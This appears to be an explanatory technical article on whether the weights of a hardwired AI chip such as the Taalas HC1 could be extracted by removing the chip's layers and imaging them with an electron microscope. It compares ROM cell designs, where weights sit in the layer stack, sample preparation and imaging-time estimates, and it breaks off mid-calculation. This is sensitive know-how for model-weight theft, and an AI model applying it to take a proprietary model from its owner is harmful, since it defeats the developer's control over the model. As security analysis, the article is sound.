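# Extracting model weights from hardwired chips by physical reverse engineering

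## Chips with an AI model built in, and why their secrecy matters

A hardwired AI chip has the weights of one AI model built into its physical structure at manufacture. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture (which calculations happen in which order), they determine what the model does. Most AI chips can run any model that fits in their memory, while a hardwired chip runs only its built-in model but is faster and uses less power. The running example here is the HC1, which the Toronto company Taalas unveiled in February 2026.

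Since the weights are part of the chip's structure, someone with the right equipment might recover them by removing the chip's layers one at a time, imaging each under a microscope and decoding the images. Reverse engineers have recovered other stored secrets from chips this way, but nobody has publicly done it for a language model. The difficulty would matter most to a supplier who wants to hand over the chips while keeping the model secret.

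### Weights, and where an ordinary chip keeps them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the text so far into lists of numbers, then multiplies them by its weights and adds up the products in each of a few dozen stages to predict the next token. The HC1's model is Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in July 2024 (Willison, 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*). The "8B" stands for its roughly 8 billion weights. Training sets the weights through a very long series of small corrections, and this is the expensive part. The trained weights can be stored in a file, and anyone with the file and the architecture can run the model, train it further or pass it on.

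An ordinary AI chip, such as a graphics processor (GPU), leaves the factory with no model in it. Its operator loads the weights into memory and can replace them later. Most of that memory is DRAM, the cheap, dense kind also used as main memory in laptops, and it sits outside the processor. Bajic, Taalas's co-founder and chief executive, gives a manufacturing reason for this in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, his launch post for the HC1. DRAM packs far more data into a given area than the memory types that a standard chip process can produce, but nobody can build a compute chip with a DRAM process. The two therefore stay separate, and a processor waits thousands of times longer to read DRAM than to read its own on-chip memory.

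Chip makers reduce the problem with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM mounted right beside the processor. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* mentions up to 216 gigabytes of it, delivering 7 terabytes a second, in accelerators like Microsoft's Maia 200. At 16 bits each, a common format for published models, 8 billion weights fill 16 gigabytes, and a chip has to read nearly all of them to produce one token for one user. At 7 terabytes a second, plain token-by-token generation therefore gives a single user at most about 440 tokens a second, however fast the chip multiplies. Operators usually get more out of the hardware by serving many users together, so that each read of the weights is used for all of them.

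A hardwired chip doesn't have to move weights from memory to the circuits that multiply by them, because the weights are built into those circuits. In exchange, its designers give up the ability to load any other weights.

### The parts of a chip

Manufacturers make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. They print the same circuit many times across each wafer, then cut the wafer into rectangles called dies. Each die ends up inside the black package that most people think of as the chip.

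The transistors lie at the bottom of the circuit, in the silicon. A transistor is a switch: a voltage on one terminal decides whether current can pass between two others. The metal layers sit above the transistors and contain very fine wiring, with insulating material between the layers. Advanced chips usually have between ten and twenty metal layers. Wires on different layers can cross without touching. Where the designer wants a connection, the manufacturer puts a via, a small vertical plug of metal from one layer to the next. The presence or absence of a via at an agreed spot can therefore store a value.

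The manufacturer prints these patterns using masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer. Light transfers the pattern from the mask to a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and chemical steps then turn it into silicon, metal or insulator. Each layer needs at least one mask. A full set for an advanced chip costs millions of dollars, and a designer who changes a wire has to pay for new masks for the layers involved. Every die made from the same set of masks carries the same pattern, apart from defects, so someone taking the chip apart can use other dies as spares.

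Mask ROM is read-only memory whose contents come from these masks. Nobody writes to it after manufacture, and it keeps its contents without power.

A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as 28 nm or 6 nm. The number once matched the size of a real feature on the chip, but it has long been only a label. A smaller number still means smaller, more crowded features, which make the chip harder to image.

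### The Taalas HC1

On its product page, Taalas describes the HC1 as a "Technology Demonstrator" built on the 6 nm process (N6) of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, with 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres. That is close to the largest die that a manufacturer can print in a single exposure. Bajic told The Next Platform, for *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, that a card with one HC1 draws about 200 watts and a server with ten of them 2,500.

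Taalas says its chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. heise online compared this with other hardware running the same model: around 230 tokens a second for Nvidia's H200 GPU by Nvidia's own baseline, 609 for Groq, 916 for SambaNova and 1,936 for Cerebras. Taalas's claim to be nearly ten times faster than the state of the art is therefore a comparison with Cerebras. By these figures, the chip is over 70 times faster than the H200. There were no independent benchmarks at launch, but heise's journalists tried the public chatbot and saw almost 16,000 tokens a second, so Taalas's figure is at least roughly right.

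The HC1 holds its model in permanent mask ROM, but it also has SRAM, a fast rewritable memory that loses its contents when the power is off. The SRAM stores intermediate results for the text the model is working on, and it can also hold adapters, small sets of changeable weights that adjust the fixed model's behaviour. Bajic names low-rank adapters (LoRAs), a common and compact type, and says that users can configure how much text the model takes in at once. An adapter in SRAM doesn't change the chip's structure, so images of the layers would show the fixed model without it.

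Very little of the chip changes from one model to another, which may be the most informative detail for readout. The Next Platform reports that a new model requires changes to two metal layers. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) gives the count as two layers out of more than a hundred, a total that must include many patterned layers besides the metal wiring. Taalas can reuse the rest as a base die, which is how it gets from a set of weights to working cards in about two months. Whatever distinguishes one model from another on this platform, including the weights, therefore has to be in those two layers. Taalas has not disclosed the exact scheme, beyond saying that a single transistor can store a weight and do the multiplication that goes with it.

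One HC1 holds about 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Taalas expects its next-generation chip, HC2, to hold around 20 billion, and plans to spread larger models over many chips. Paresh Kharya, the company's vice president of products, spoke of a few tens of chips even for trillions of weights. That looks optimistic, since one trillion weights would take fifty chips at 20 billion each. With either count, anyone extracting the weights of a large hardwired model would have to read many different dies instead of one.

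### How much data there is to recover

Storing a weight in fewer bits saves space but makes the weight less precise. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, a 6-bit number 64, a 4-bit number 16 and a 3-bit number only 8. Quantization converts a model's weights to a format with fewer bits, usually by rounding each one to the nearest available value. Models can be quantized a surprising amount before their answers get noticeably worse.

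The HC1 stores its weights at quite low precision, as a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers. Bajic concedes that the result is somewhat worse than the same model on a GPU, which he attributes to the lack of a standard low-precision format when the design work began. HC2 is to use a standard 4-bit format. heise online wrote that it was unclear how much the loss of quality would matter on tasks harder than simple chat.

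Taalas has not published the proportions of the mixture, so any figure for the total is an estimate. Assume an average of 4 bits:

8 billion weights × 4 bits = 32 billion bits = 4 billion bytes, or about 4 GB.

An average of 4 bits would mean that one weight in three uses the 6-bit format and the rest use the 3-bit one. The total would be 3 GB if every weight had 3 bits and 6 GB if every weight had 6, so the assumption can't be off by much. Bajic told The Next Platform that one transistor in the ROM stores four bits, which also suggests an average near 4, though this doesn't fit well with a 3-bit base format and may be a simplification.

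Four gigabytes of data fits on the cheapest memory stick, and a quantized Llama 3.1 8B will run, slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card. Reading that much data off a physical object is much harder, because someone has to find and interpret each of the 32 billion bits.

### Who makes these chips, and for which models

Hardwired chips have quickly gone from a start-up's demonstration to a major manufacturer's plans. Taalas built the HC1 with 24 people and about $30 million, and offered access to it through a chatbot and an online service, but did not announce a price for the chip. On 6 August 2026, AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, announced an agreement to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval (AMD, 2026). AMD said it would add the technology to its own line of AI accelerators and develop systems that combine it with its Instinct GPUs. It did not name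 a hardwired product or the AI model one would contain.

AMD said that it completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November, according to the Korean news report *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). AMD's quarterly report gives the price as about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which AMD pays up to $1.4 billion only if certain conditions are met. The Turkish article *AMD, yapay zeka çipi girişimi Taalas'ı yaklaşık 2,9 milyar dolara satın aldı* (Webrazzi, 2026) gives the same total.

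No hardwired chip containing a secret model is publicly known, though one could have been ordered privately. Taalas has concentrated on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and the candidates for its first large one were Llama and DeepSeek. The Next Platform speculated that Anthropic or OpenAI might order hardwired chips for their own models, but it did not report any talks. OpenAI has developed a chip with Broadcom, called Jalapeño, but it is an ordinary accelerator designed to work with all language models, so the weights are loaded as data.

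### What the secrecy would be for

Suppose a government wants to run a capable AI model inside its own borders, on machines it controls, and the model's developer is willing to let it use the model but not have a copy. Today the developer has two obvious options. It can sell access over a network, which keeps the weights in its own data centres but leaves the customer dependent on a connection the developer can cut. Or it can deliver the weights as a file for the customer's own hardware, which the customer can then keep, copy, alter or pass on. A hardwired chip could avoid both problems, because it runs the model without a connection to the developer or a file of weights, but only if the customer cannot extract the weights from the chip. If the customer can read them by opening a few chips, the developer has in effect handed over a copy. A capable state is also the kind of customer that might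 have the laboratories and patience to try.

The HC1 is no test of that offer, because its model, Llama 3.1 8B, isn't secret. Meta published the weights in 2024, and downloading them takes minutes. Any secret in the chip would be Taalas's own method of fitting the weights into so little space. Public weights are useful to a researcher, though. Someone who took an HC1 apart and decoded its two model-specific layers could compare the result with Meta's file, allowing for the quantization, and see how many of the 8 billion numbers were right.

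## How weights are written into the structure of a chip

Anyone decoding images of a hardwired chip first has to know which physical feature encodes a weight. Depending on the design, it could be a metal plug, the route of a wire, an impurity in the silicon or the structure of an adding circuit. These features lie at different depths, and some don't show in an ordinary image. Taalas keeps its cell design secret, but its patent filings and several published designs give a fair idea of the options.

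### How a mask ROM cell works

A mask ROM is a grid of transistors, with wires called word lines running along the rows and bit lines running down the columns. Tekmos' *The Design of a Masked ROM*, a chip company's account of a memory meant to work at 300 °C, describes a cell with one transistor per bit. The transistor's gate, the terminal that switches it on and off, connects to the word line. Its source connects to ground (zero volts). Its drain connects to the bit line only where the designer has placed a contact.

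Tekmos' *High Temperature ROM Design* describes the read cycle. Between reads, a helper transistor holds each bit line at a high voltage, which is called precharging. To read a row, the circuit switches off the helpers and raises the voltage on one word line, which turns on the transistors along it. If a cell has a contact, charge drains from its bit line through the transistor to ground and the line's voltage drops; otherwise, the line stays high. A sense amplifier then converts each bit line's voltage to a 0 or 1.

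Engineers call this arrangement NOR. In the main alternative, NAND, the transistors form chains, and current has to pass through a whole chain to reach the bit line. Chains save space but read more slowly. Tekmos had used NAND for all its earlier ROMs and switched to NOR for speed, which also matters a great deal in a language-model chip.

Chips differ in which physical state represents a 1. The patent text *Method for reading ROM cell* describes a cell in which a via between the bit line and the drain means 0 and a missing via means 1. In the vintage chip described in *Two dies in one package* (2021), the presence of a transistor means 1. Someone decoding a one-bit cell can try both mappings. A four-bit cell has 16 states, which can be matched to 16 values in about 21 trillion ways, so guessing is impractical. The mapping has to be worked out from the circuits that read the cell, from statistics,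 or from a model whose weights are already public.

### Where the value can sit

The deepest place to store a value is in the silicon itself, by doping it, which means adding small amounts of other elements to change how it conducts. An extra dose under a transistor's gate can raise the voltage needed to switch it on above anything the word line supplies. The transistor is then permanently off, and the cell behaves as if it had no transistor. Because the transistor has the same shape as its neighbours, ordinary images show no difference from above or below. Reverse engineers have to stain the silicon with a chemical that attacks it at different rates depending on the doping. If the difference is too slight for a stain to show, they can detect it only electrically, for instance by measuring whether the transistor conducts.

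A designer can also leave the transistor out. *ROM* (2021), a set of teaching slides from the Milwaukee School of Engineering, calls this a diffusion ROM. The cell lacks the doped region that would form the source or drain, which changes the outline of the doped area. The value is therefore visible without a stain, either from above once the wiring is removed or from below through thinned silicon.

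Values stored in the transistors themselves are relatively easy to see on old chips. A close-up in *Two dies in one package* shows each transistor as an oval bubble, where the insulating oxide is thin enough for the metal above it to act as a gate. On Intel's 8087, an arithmetic chip from 1980, the silicon is visible only once the metal is gone. *Two bits per transistor* (2018) shows part of the chip's ROM before and after acid removed the metal. Intel made the ROM's transistors in four sizes, which pass different amounts of current, so each one stores two bits. On an advanced chip, many metal layers cover the transistors, which makes it more attractive to read values stored in them from below.

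When a chip stores values in its contacts or vias, each value depends on whether a metal plug joins two conductors, so all the transistors can be identical. A via connects two layers of wiring, while a contact connects the silicon to the wiring. Removing the wire above a plug exposes it as a spot of metal surrounded by insulator. Reaching the plug from below requires removing the silicon and any lower wiring first. Neither approach requires a stain to make the plug visible.

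The remaining option is a metal link, a short piece of wire that is present or absent, or leads to one line or another. An analyst can see it from above after removing the layers over it, or from below after removing the silicon and the lower layers.

Storing the weights in metal has a big commercial advantage for hardwired AI chips. Manufacturers build a chip from the bottom up, so if only the wiring differs between models, they can process wafers up to the wiring in advance and add the weights late. They also need new masks for only a few layers. A designer who wants cheap, quick model updates therefore has good reason to put the weights in metal, where they are also visible under a microscope without staining.

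### Ternary weights: Ankhdjet and BitROM

The best-documented cell of this kind comes from *Ankhdjet* (Pai, 2026), in which an independent researcher presents an open-source program that turns a published model into the mask pattern for a ROM. The program accepts only ternary models, whose weights are each −1, 0 or +1. Such a weight carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits and needs no multiplier, because the circuit only adds the input, subtracts it or skips it. The best-known family of ternary models, BitNet, is trained with this restriction from the start, and its 2-billion-weight version reportedly performs about as well as full-precision models of similar size.

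Ankhdjet's cell is similar to the one Tekmos describes, but each column has two bit lines, a plus line and a minus line. The designer connects the transistor's drain to the plus line for +1, to the minus line for −1 and to neither for 0. Both lines start a read at high voltage. The plus line drops if the weight is +1, the minus line drops if it is −1, and both stay high if it is 0.

The connection consists of a via low in the metal stack and a short sideways piece of wire, which Pai calls a jog. Only these connections differ between models. Pai tested this by taking two designs that differed only in their weight patterns through all the checks a chip design must pass before manufacture. As an intermediate step in producing the mask, the program writes the weights as a plain text grid with a plus sign, minus sign or zero for each cell, and a perfect readout of the chip would reproduce this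 grid.

The test chip holds only 2,048 weights, in an array of 64 rows and 32 columns. Of these, 500 are +1, 513 are −1 and 1,035 are zero. Pai submitted it to a shared manufacturing run at the 130 nm node and expects silicon in 2027. A real model wouldn't fit at that node. Each cell takes 2.21 square micrometres, so the 2.08 billion ternary weights of the BitNet model would need about 4,600 square millimetres for the cells alone, more than five times the area of the HC1. The test chip still looks useful as a target for readout research, because its weight pattern is public and anyone could check a decoded image against it cell by cell.

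Microsoft publishes its BitNet model in both 16-bit and ternary form. When Pai applied the standard rounding rule to the 16-bit weights, 98.5% of the 2,084 million results matched the ternary release. The other 32 million or so differed because the weights lay near a rounding boundary. Anyone checking a readout of the HC1 against Meta's file would therefore see some mismatches caused by quantization, not by misread images.

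*BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) packs the weights more tightly by storing two ternary weights in each transistor, one at its source and one at its drain. Each terminal connects to one of three lines, which stand for 0, +1 and −1. To read the weight on one side, the circuit puts a different voltage on each of that side's three lines: half the supply voltage for 0, a quarter for +1 and zero for −1. It then measures which voltage comes through the transistor to the other side. To read the other weight, the circuit swaps the roles of the two sides.

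One BitROM array has 2,048 rows and 1,024 columns and holds about 4.2 million weights. Its lines run through the bottom three metal layers at the tightest spacing the manufacturing rules allow. Zhang and colleagues completed a layout for the 65 nm node and evaluated it by simulation, without making a chip.

Damage and imaging errors would be easier to detect in BitROM than in Ankhdjet. BitROM encodes a zero as a connection, so a terminal that seems to connect to nothing must be a damaged spot or a bad image, and the decoding software can flag it. In Ankhdjet a missing connection is a valid zero, and about half the cells in the test pattern are zeros. A via lost during layer removal would turn a +1 or −1 into 0 with no sign of an error.

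### Weights as wiring

Both ROM designs store each weight at a known spot in a regular grid. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chip without such a grid. Liu and colleagues wanted to hardwire gpt-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI with roughly 120 billion weights, most of them 4-bit. Giving every weight its own fixed multiplier would take more than 200 transistors per weight and about 176,000 square millimetres of silicon at the 5 nm node. The design would need more than 200 dies, each with different weights and its own masks, and they estimate that the masks would cost over $6 billion.

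Their way out relies on the fact that a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values. Each output of a layer is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights, and inputs that share a weight can be added together before the multiplication. Take the inputs 5, 1 and 4 with the weights 2, 3 and 2:

2 × 5 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 2 × (5 + 4) + 3 × 1 = 21

The right-hand version needs two multiplications instead of three. In gpt-oss, where 2,880 inputs may feed one output, 16 multipliers replace 2,880. The circuit for each output, which Liu and colleagues call a hardwired neuron, has 16 regions, one for each possible weight value. A wire connects each input to the region that matches its weight, and the wire's endpoint is the only record of that weight.

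All of these wires run in metal layers 8 to 11. The transistors and the lower wiring are the same on every chip, so the 16 different chips that hold the model can share 60 of the 70 mask layers. Liu and colleagues chose the upper layers to save money, since the features there are larger and the masks cheaper. They evaluated the design from its layout and did not manufacture it.

This choice puts the weight-carrying layers near the top of the chip, so there is less to remove before reaching them, and their features are relatively coarse. But reading the weights requires tracing each wire across four layers and through the vias between them, and one break in the images could lose the connection. The tracing only has to show which region a wire reaches, not which socket in the region, because the order in which a region adds its inputs makes no difference.

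### Weights as arithmetic

It is also possible to build a weight into the calculating circuit itself, with no memory cell and no standard multiplier. Li (2025), in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, proposes this fixed logic for 28 nm and 40 nm chips, with the weight 0.375 as an example. In binary it is 0.011, which means a quarter plus an eighth:

0.375 × x = x/4 + x/8

A chip can multiply x by a fixed weight of 0.375 by adding x/4 and x/8. Dividing a binary number by 4 moves its digits two places to the right, and dividing by 8 moves them three places. The chip can do this by attaching the wires two or three positions along, which takes no logic gates (the small circuits that combine bits). It then needs only an adder to sum the two shifted copies. If x is 40, the copies are 10 and 5, and the adder produces 15. Li counts 16 gates for this, compared with 250 for a multiplier that accepts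 any weight.

Subtraction sometimes gives a shorter circuit. Computing 7x as 4x + 2x + x takes two additions, while computing it as 8x − x takes one subtraction. Li also sets very small weights, such as those with magnitude below 1/64, to zero and removes their circuits. By Li's figures, this applies to 15–25% of the weights in typical quantized models.

Reading weights from fixed logic would mean rebuilding the netlist for at least a large part of the chip and working out which constant each group of gates multiplies by. The 0.375 circuit would be easy to recognise on its own, as an adder that takes two copies of the same input at different offsets. But design software tends to merge and simplify neighbouring circuits, so a weight might not have its own group of gates. The original values of the removed weights can't be recovered from the chip, but the chip runs without them too, so a copy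 with zeros in their place would behave the same way.

A large language model probably could not be built this way, though. In Li's simulation, a unit that multiplies by a fixed weight and adds the result to a running total takes 243 gates. A simple gate has four transistors, so a model with 1.1 billion weights would need about a trillion transistors if every weight had its own unit, roughly twenty times as many as the HC1 has. Li nevertheless projects that a model of that size would fit on a single die of 520 square millimetres, because the area estimate assumes compact, ROM-like storage at 0.12 square micrometres per bit. A chip of the projected size would therefore hold its weights in something much closer to a mask ROM, from which they would be easier to read, and Li's estimate that extraction would take over $50,000 in specialised equipment has to be judged on that basis. The evidence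 so far consists of simulations and a prototype on an FPGA, a chip whose logic users can reconfigure, where general multipliers used 1.81 times as many logic blocks as fixed ones.

### What is known about Taalas's cell

The HC1 is the only finished product among these chips, but it has the fewest published details. Bajic told The Next Platform little about how a single transistor stores four bits and multiplies by them, beyond saying that the scheme is "fully digital" and relies on a trick the company doesn't want to broadcast. Taalas designed the circuits from scratch and did much of the layout by hand. The statement that two metal layers are changed is the reporter's wording, not a quotation from the company.

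Bajic's claim is consistent with the chip's transistor count and area. One transistor for each of 8 billion weights would use about 15% of the chip's 53 billion transistors, leaving the rest for SRAM and logic. The 815-square-millimetre die has about 0.1 square micrometres per weight, including each weight's share of everything else on the chip. Pai estimates that a one-transistor ternary cell in a 7 nm-class process takes 0.07 square micrometres, so a one-transistor cell could plausibly fit.

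"Fully digital" also rules out storing weights as intermediate voltage levels. BitROM's cell depends on distinguishing such levels, and Pai calculates that the margins become too small near the 16 nm node. At a supply of 0.75 volts, an eighth of the supply is only 94 millivolts. A 6 nm chip that stored weights this way would have much the same problem.

Two of Taalas's patent filings give more detail than the interviews. Pai's account of *Mask Programmable ROM Using Shared Connections* describes an array with one transistor per cell, where vias determine which bit line each transistor connects to. Neighbouring cells share connections, which according to the filing gives the array a high density. The description stops at the output of the sense amplifiers, so it doesn't cover how the chip multiplies.

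The other filing, *Large Parameter Set Computation Accelerator Using Memory with Parameter Encoding*, does cover multiplication. According to its abstract, multiplier circuits produce a set of outputs, memory cells hold addresses that correspond to weight values, and a selection circuit uses an address to select the corresponding output.

Outsiders have combined these details into a plausible guess about the design. Suppose the weights have 4 bits and the current input is 3. A shared group of multipliers computes 3 times each of the 16 possible weight values, once. Each cell that needs to multiply this input then only has to let the right product through, which might take just one transistor. Thousands of weights can use the same input, so the 16 multipliers add very little circuitry per weight. With 8-bit weights, the chip would need 256 products for each input, which could explain why Taalas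 uses so few bits.

Pai thinks, more conventionally, that the sense amplifiers recover the stored bits and ordinary logic multiplies by them. This is hard to reconcile with Bajic's claim that the transistor also does the multiplication, unless Bajic was speaking loosely. Neither view has been confirmed, and a patent filing describes what a company wants to protect, which may differ from what it built.

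The disagreement matters less for readout than it seems. On both views, the weight is stored in how a transistor connects to the wires around it, which is consistent with a chip that changes only two metal layers between models. The views differ on whether a connection represents bits of the weight or the address of a product. The base die sets this encoding, so someone would have to work it out only once for all models built on that die.

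One transistor could hold four bits if there were 16 distinguishable ways to connect it, for example to one of four lines at the drain and one of four at the source. *ENCODED READ-ONLY MEMORY AND DECODER*, a patent text with no stated link to Taalas, claims a ROM cell with two bit lines running across it. If Taalas uses a scheme of this kind, the 32 billion bits estimated earlier would be stored as about 8 billion small patterns, each with 16 possible shapes.

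It is unclear whether the "two layers" include vias. In the ROM filing, vias select the bit line. The press reports mention only metal, but people in the industry often use that word loosely for everything above the transistors. An imaging team would therefore have to plan for two metal layers and the vias that touch them.

### Values outside the fixed array

The large weight matrices make up most of a language model, but a complete copy also needs several other sets of numbers, which a designer may store elsewhere on the chip or off it.

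The largest set is usually the embeddings, a table with one list of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary. The model first looks up each token's list. At the end, an output layer of the same size turns the final result into a score for every possible next token. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of these tables has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers, so together they hold about 1.05 billion numbers, or 13% of the model. A lookup reads only one row per token, so there is little reason to use the fastest circuits for it. Li leaves the embeddings to the host computer. Pai does the same with the BitNet model's output layer, which shares its 16-bit numbers with the embedding table. Taalas hasn't said where the HC1 stores these tables.

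Scales are fewer but harder to do without. A quantized weight is a small whole number or a similar code, and the chip has to multiply it by a scale to restore the original range. BitNet uses one scale for each grid of weights. Other formats use far more. In one common 4-bit standard, every 32 weights share an 8-bit scale, so 8 billion weights would need 250 million scales. Pai's program had to reject a family of ternary models with separate scales for groups of weights, because its ROM could hold the signs but not the scales. A readout of such an array would recover the sign of every weight, but not the relative sizes of weights in different groups.

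Normalization values are learned numbers that adjust the signals between stages and keep them in a workable range. Llama 3.1 8B has only about 266,000 of them. They could be in a small separate ROM, in SRAM or in fixed logic, where a reverse engineer who looked only at the main array would miss them.

The HC1 stores adapters in SRAM, so they leave no trace in the chip's layers. They can affect a model's performance more than their size suggests. When Zhang and colleagues added adapters amounting to 0.22% of the weights to Falcon3-7B, a ternary model, the model's share of exactly correct answers on a reading test rose from 3.8% to 12.1%. If a supplier put its most valuable training into an adapter, images of the chip would yield only the weaker base model.

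A copy of the model doesn't need the intermediate results in SRAM, known as the KV cache, because it produces its own as it runs.

The table below lists the layers that differ between models and what encodes the weights in each design. Someone without prior knowledge of the design would also have to study the fixed layers once to learn how the circuits address the weights and what each pattern means.

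| Design | What carries a weight | Layers to image for the weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | Probably the connections of a one-transistor ROM cell; exact scheme undisclosed | Two metal layers and the vias that touch them | Manufactured |
| Ankhdjet | Drain joined to a plus line, a minus line or neither | One low via layer and its metal jogs | Test chip submitted, silicon expected in 2027 |
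| BitROM | Source and drain each joined to one of three lines | Metal layers 1 to 3 and their vias | Laid out and simulated |
| Hardwired-Neurons unit | Route of each input wire to one of 16 regions | Metal layers 8 to 11 and their vias | Laid out and simulated |
| Immutable Tensor Architecture | Shift-and-add circuits, or ROM-like storage in the area estimate | For fixed logic, the transistors and all the signal wiring | Simulated, with an FPGA prototype of the multipliers |

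## Exposing and imaging the layers

The layers that carry the weights are inside a sealed package, with other layers above and below them. Reverse engineers have an established method for reaching such layers, but it destroys the chip. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 publications in the field, identifies five stages: preparing the sample, imaging it, joining the images, recognising the features they show, and extracting a netlist, which lists the circuit's components and the connections between them. The first three stages produce a stack of aligned images, one for each layer, and the last two are done in software.

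### Opening the package and cutting up a spare

An analyst must first remove the chip's package without cracking or scratching the die. Most packages are plastic, which labs usually remove with acid, though some covers come off mechanically. Advanced packages may have several dies under one metal lid, which the lab mills away. For *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019), a study of a ROM inside a PC processor, the researchers first had to drill off a heat sink. An HC1 card draws about 200 watts, so its chip presumably has a heat sink too.

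Labs often sacrifice one chip at this point by cutting through all its layers and examining the cut edge. The cross-section shows how thick each layer is and what it is made of, which guides the choice of removal method. According to *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig et al., 2026), it also shows the process node and feature sizes, and a lab with a database of manufacturing processes may be able to identify the exact process used.

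On a hardwired chip, the cross-section could also help locate the weights. In a cut through a ROM array, most layers would look the same from cell to cell, but the layer that stores the values would have a via or a piece of wire at only some cells. If the supplier sells two models on the same base die, the analyst could compare small patches of both chips, since only the model-specific layers would differ.

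### Removing layers evenly

Delayering means removing a chip's layers one at a time and imaging each once it is exposed. Labs use chemical baths, polishing, plasmas and ion beams, and may combine them. With any method, the surface must stay flat and the removal must stop at the right depth. Operators find that depth by inspecting the surface under a microscope or using a sensor that detects when a new material appears.

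A larger area is harder to make flat. If the HC1's 815 square millimetres formed a square, each side would be about 28.5 millimetres long. Stopping everywhere within a layer 100 nanometres thick would then be like planing a floor 285 metres wide to within a millimetre. If the surface tilts, a single image cuts across several layers, showing metal in one part and vias in another. Zhang, van der Wal and colleagues, in *Fast, Full Chip Image Stitching of Nanoscale Integrated Circuits*, name this as one of the main difficulties with large dies.

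Removal can also be uneven over short distances. Residue left by removing too little hides the features underneath and changes their brightness and apparent shape. Removing too much permanently destroys part of the layer, and in a cell like Ankhdjet's, the lost vias would be misread as zeros. Removal may be more even across a large ROM array than across ordinary logic, because the array's wiring is about equally dense everywhere and should wear away at a similar rate.

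Dust is a more ordinary problem. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared images of four chips with design files in which a second team had made small changes, to see whether software could find the differences. Dust or debris caused false alarms at 161 of 3.4 million logic cells, or about 27 per square millimetre over the roughly 6 square millimetres evaluated. At that rate, one HC1 layer would have about 22,000 spots affected by dust or debris, and a single speck can cover several weights.

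The main remedy for dust and damage is to use spare chips. The defects fall in different places on each chip, so a second chip can fill the gaps left by the first. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, because each step depends on the one before and preparation mistakes are irreversible.

Spare chips also help with flatness. In the microcode study, the researchers kept the ROM region flatter by concentrating on it and not trying to preserve the rest of the chip. The HC1's weights probably cover too much of the die for a single region to contain them. But an analyst with twenty chips could divide the die into twenty regions of about 40 square millimetres each and keep a different one flat on each chip.

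Reading weights from one or two layers is also much less work than recovering a whole circuit. A full netlist needs good images of the transistors and of every layer of wiring and vias, and one ruined layer breaks connections throughout the circuit. The microcode researchers estimated that a complete processor would take several months to image and process, and would need more careful delayering than their own work did. On the HC1, the layers above the weights could be removed without full-die images, and the layers below wouldn't need them either. The analyst would still have to study the fixed layers once, but only in a few small patches of each.

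### Working from the back

An analyst can also turn the die over and remove the silicon first, which exposes the transistors and the lowest wiring early. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach as successful for whole chips at that node. The wiring layers on that side are extremely thin and uniform, which makes removal from the back faster and easier. An analyst working from the front has to remove the thick upper layers first, and any unevenness from that stage can carry down into the fine layers below.

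Labs grind the silicon down to a very thin layer, which has to be even because SEM images are very sensitive to the thickness of material at the surface. *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance* (2023) therefore proposes measuring the remaining silicon during the work. Images taken from the back of the chip are also mirrored, which is easy to correct but would scramble the weights if left uncorrected.

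The better side to expose the chip from depends on where the weights are. It is the back for Ankhdjet and BitROM, which hold them low in the wiring, and probably the front for the Hardwired-Neurons design. Taalas has not disclosed where the HC1's two model-specific layers are.

### How fine the pixels have to be

The features on advanced chips are too small for an optical microscope, so labs use a scanning electron microscope (SEM). It moves a narrow beam of electrons across the surface point by point. At each point, a detector measures the electrons that come back, which sets the brightness of one pixel. Metal and insulator return different numbers of electrons, so wires and vias stand out from their surroundings. The greyscale image shows only material at or near the surface, so labs must remove the layers above the one they want to image.

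The HC1 has 0.10 square micrometres of die area per weight, equivalent to a square about 320 nanometres wide. This is an upper limit on the average cell size, because SRAM and logic also occupy part of the die. At 10 nanometres per pixel, an image of a square that size would contain about 1,000 pixels.

Reading a cell's value requires resolving a small detail within it, such as which line a via touches. One possible four-bit cell has four lines at the drain and four at the source. If all eight ran side by side across a cell 320 nanometres wide, each would have 40 nanometres, including the gap to its neighbour, and the line itself might be 20 nanometres wide. It would be four pixels across with 5-nanometre pixels but only two with 10-nanometre pixels, which is about the minimum for seeing it at all.

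The resolution needed therefore depends on which layer carries the weights. If the weights were in a coarse upper layer whose smallest relevant feature was 100 nanometres wide, 25-nanometre pixels would also put four across that feature, and the layer would need one twenty-fifth as many pixels as at 5 nanometres. A dense one-transistor cell probably doesn't leave room for features that large, so pixels of 5 to 10 nanometres are a reasonable assumption for the HC1.

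Published work on advanced chips tends to use even finer pixels. Zhang, van der Wal and colleagues assumed 4-nanometre pixels in their estimate for a whole chip, and the microscope maker ZEISS quotes the speed of its fastest instrument for 3.5-nanometre pixels.

### How long one layer takes

The imaging time follows from the area, the pixel width and the dwell time, which is how long the beam stays on each pixel:

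pixels = area / (pixel width)²

time = pixels × dwell time

For one HC1 layer with 10-nanometre pixels and an illustrative dwell time of 100 nanoseconds:

815 × 10¹² nm² / (10 nm)² = 8.15 trillion pixels

8.15 trillion × 100 ns = 815,000 seconds, or 9.4 days

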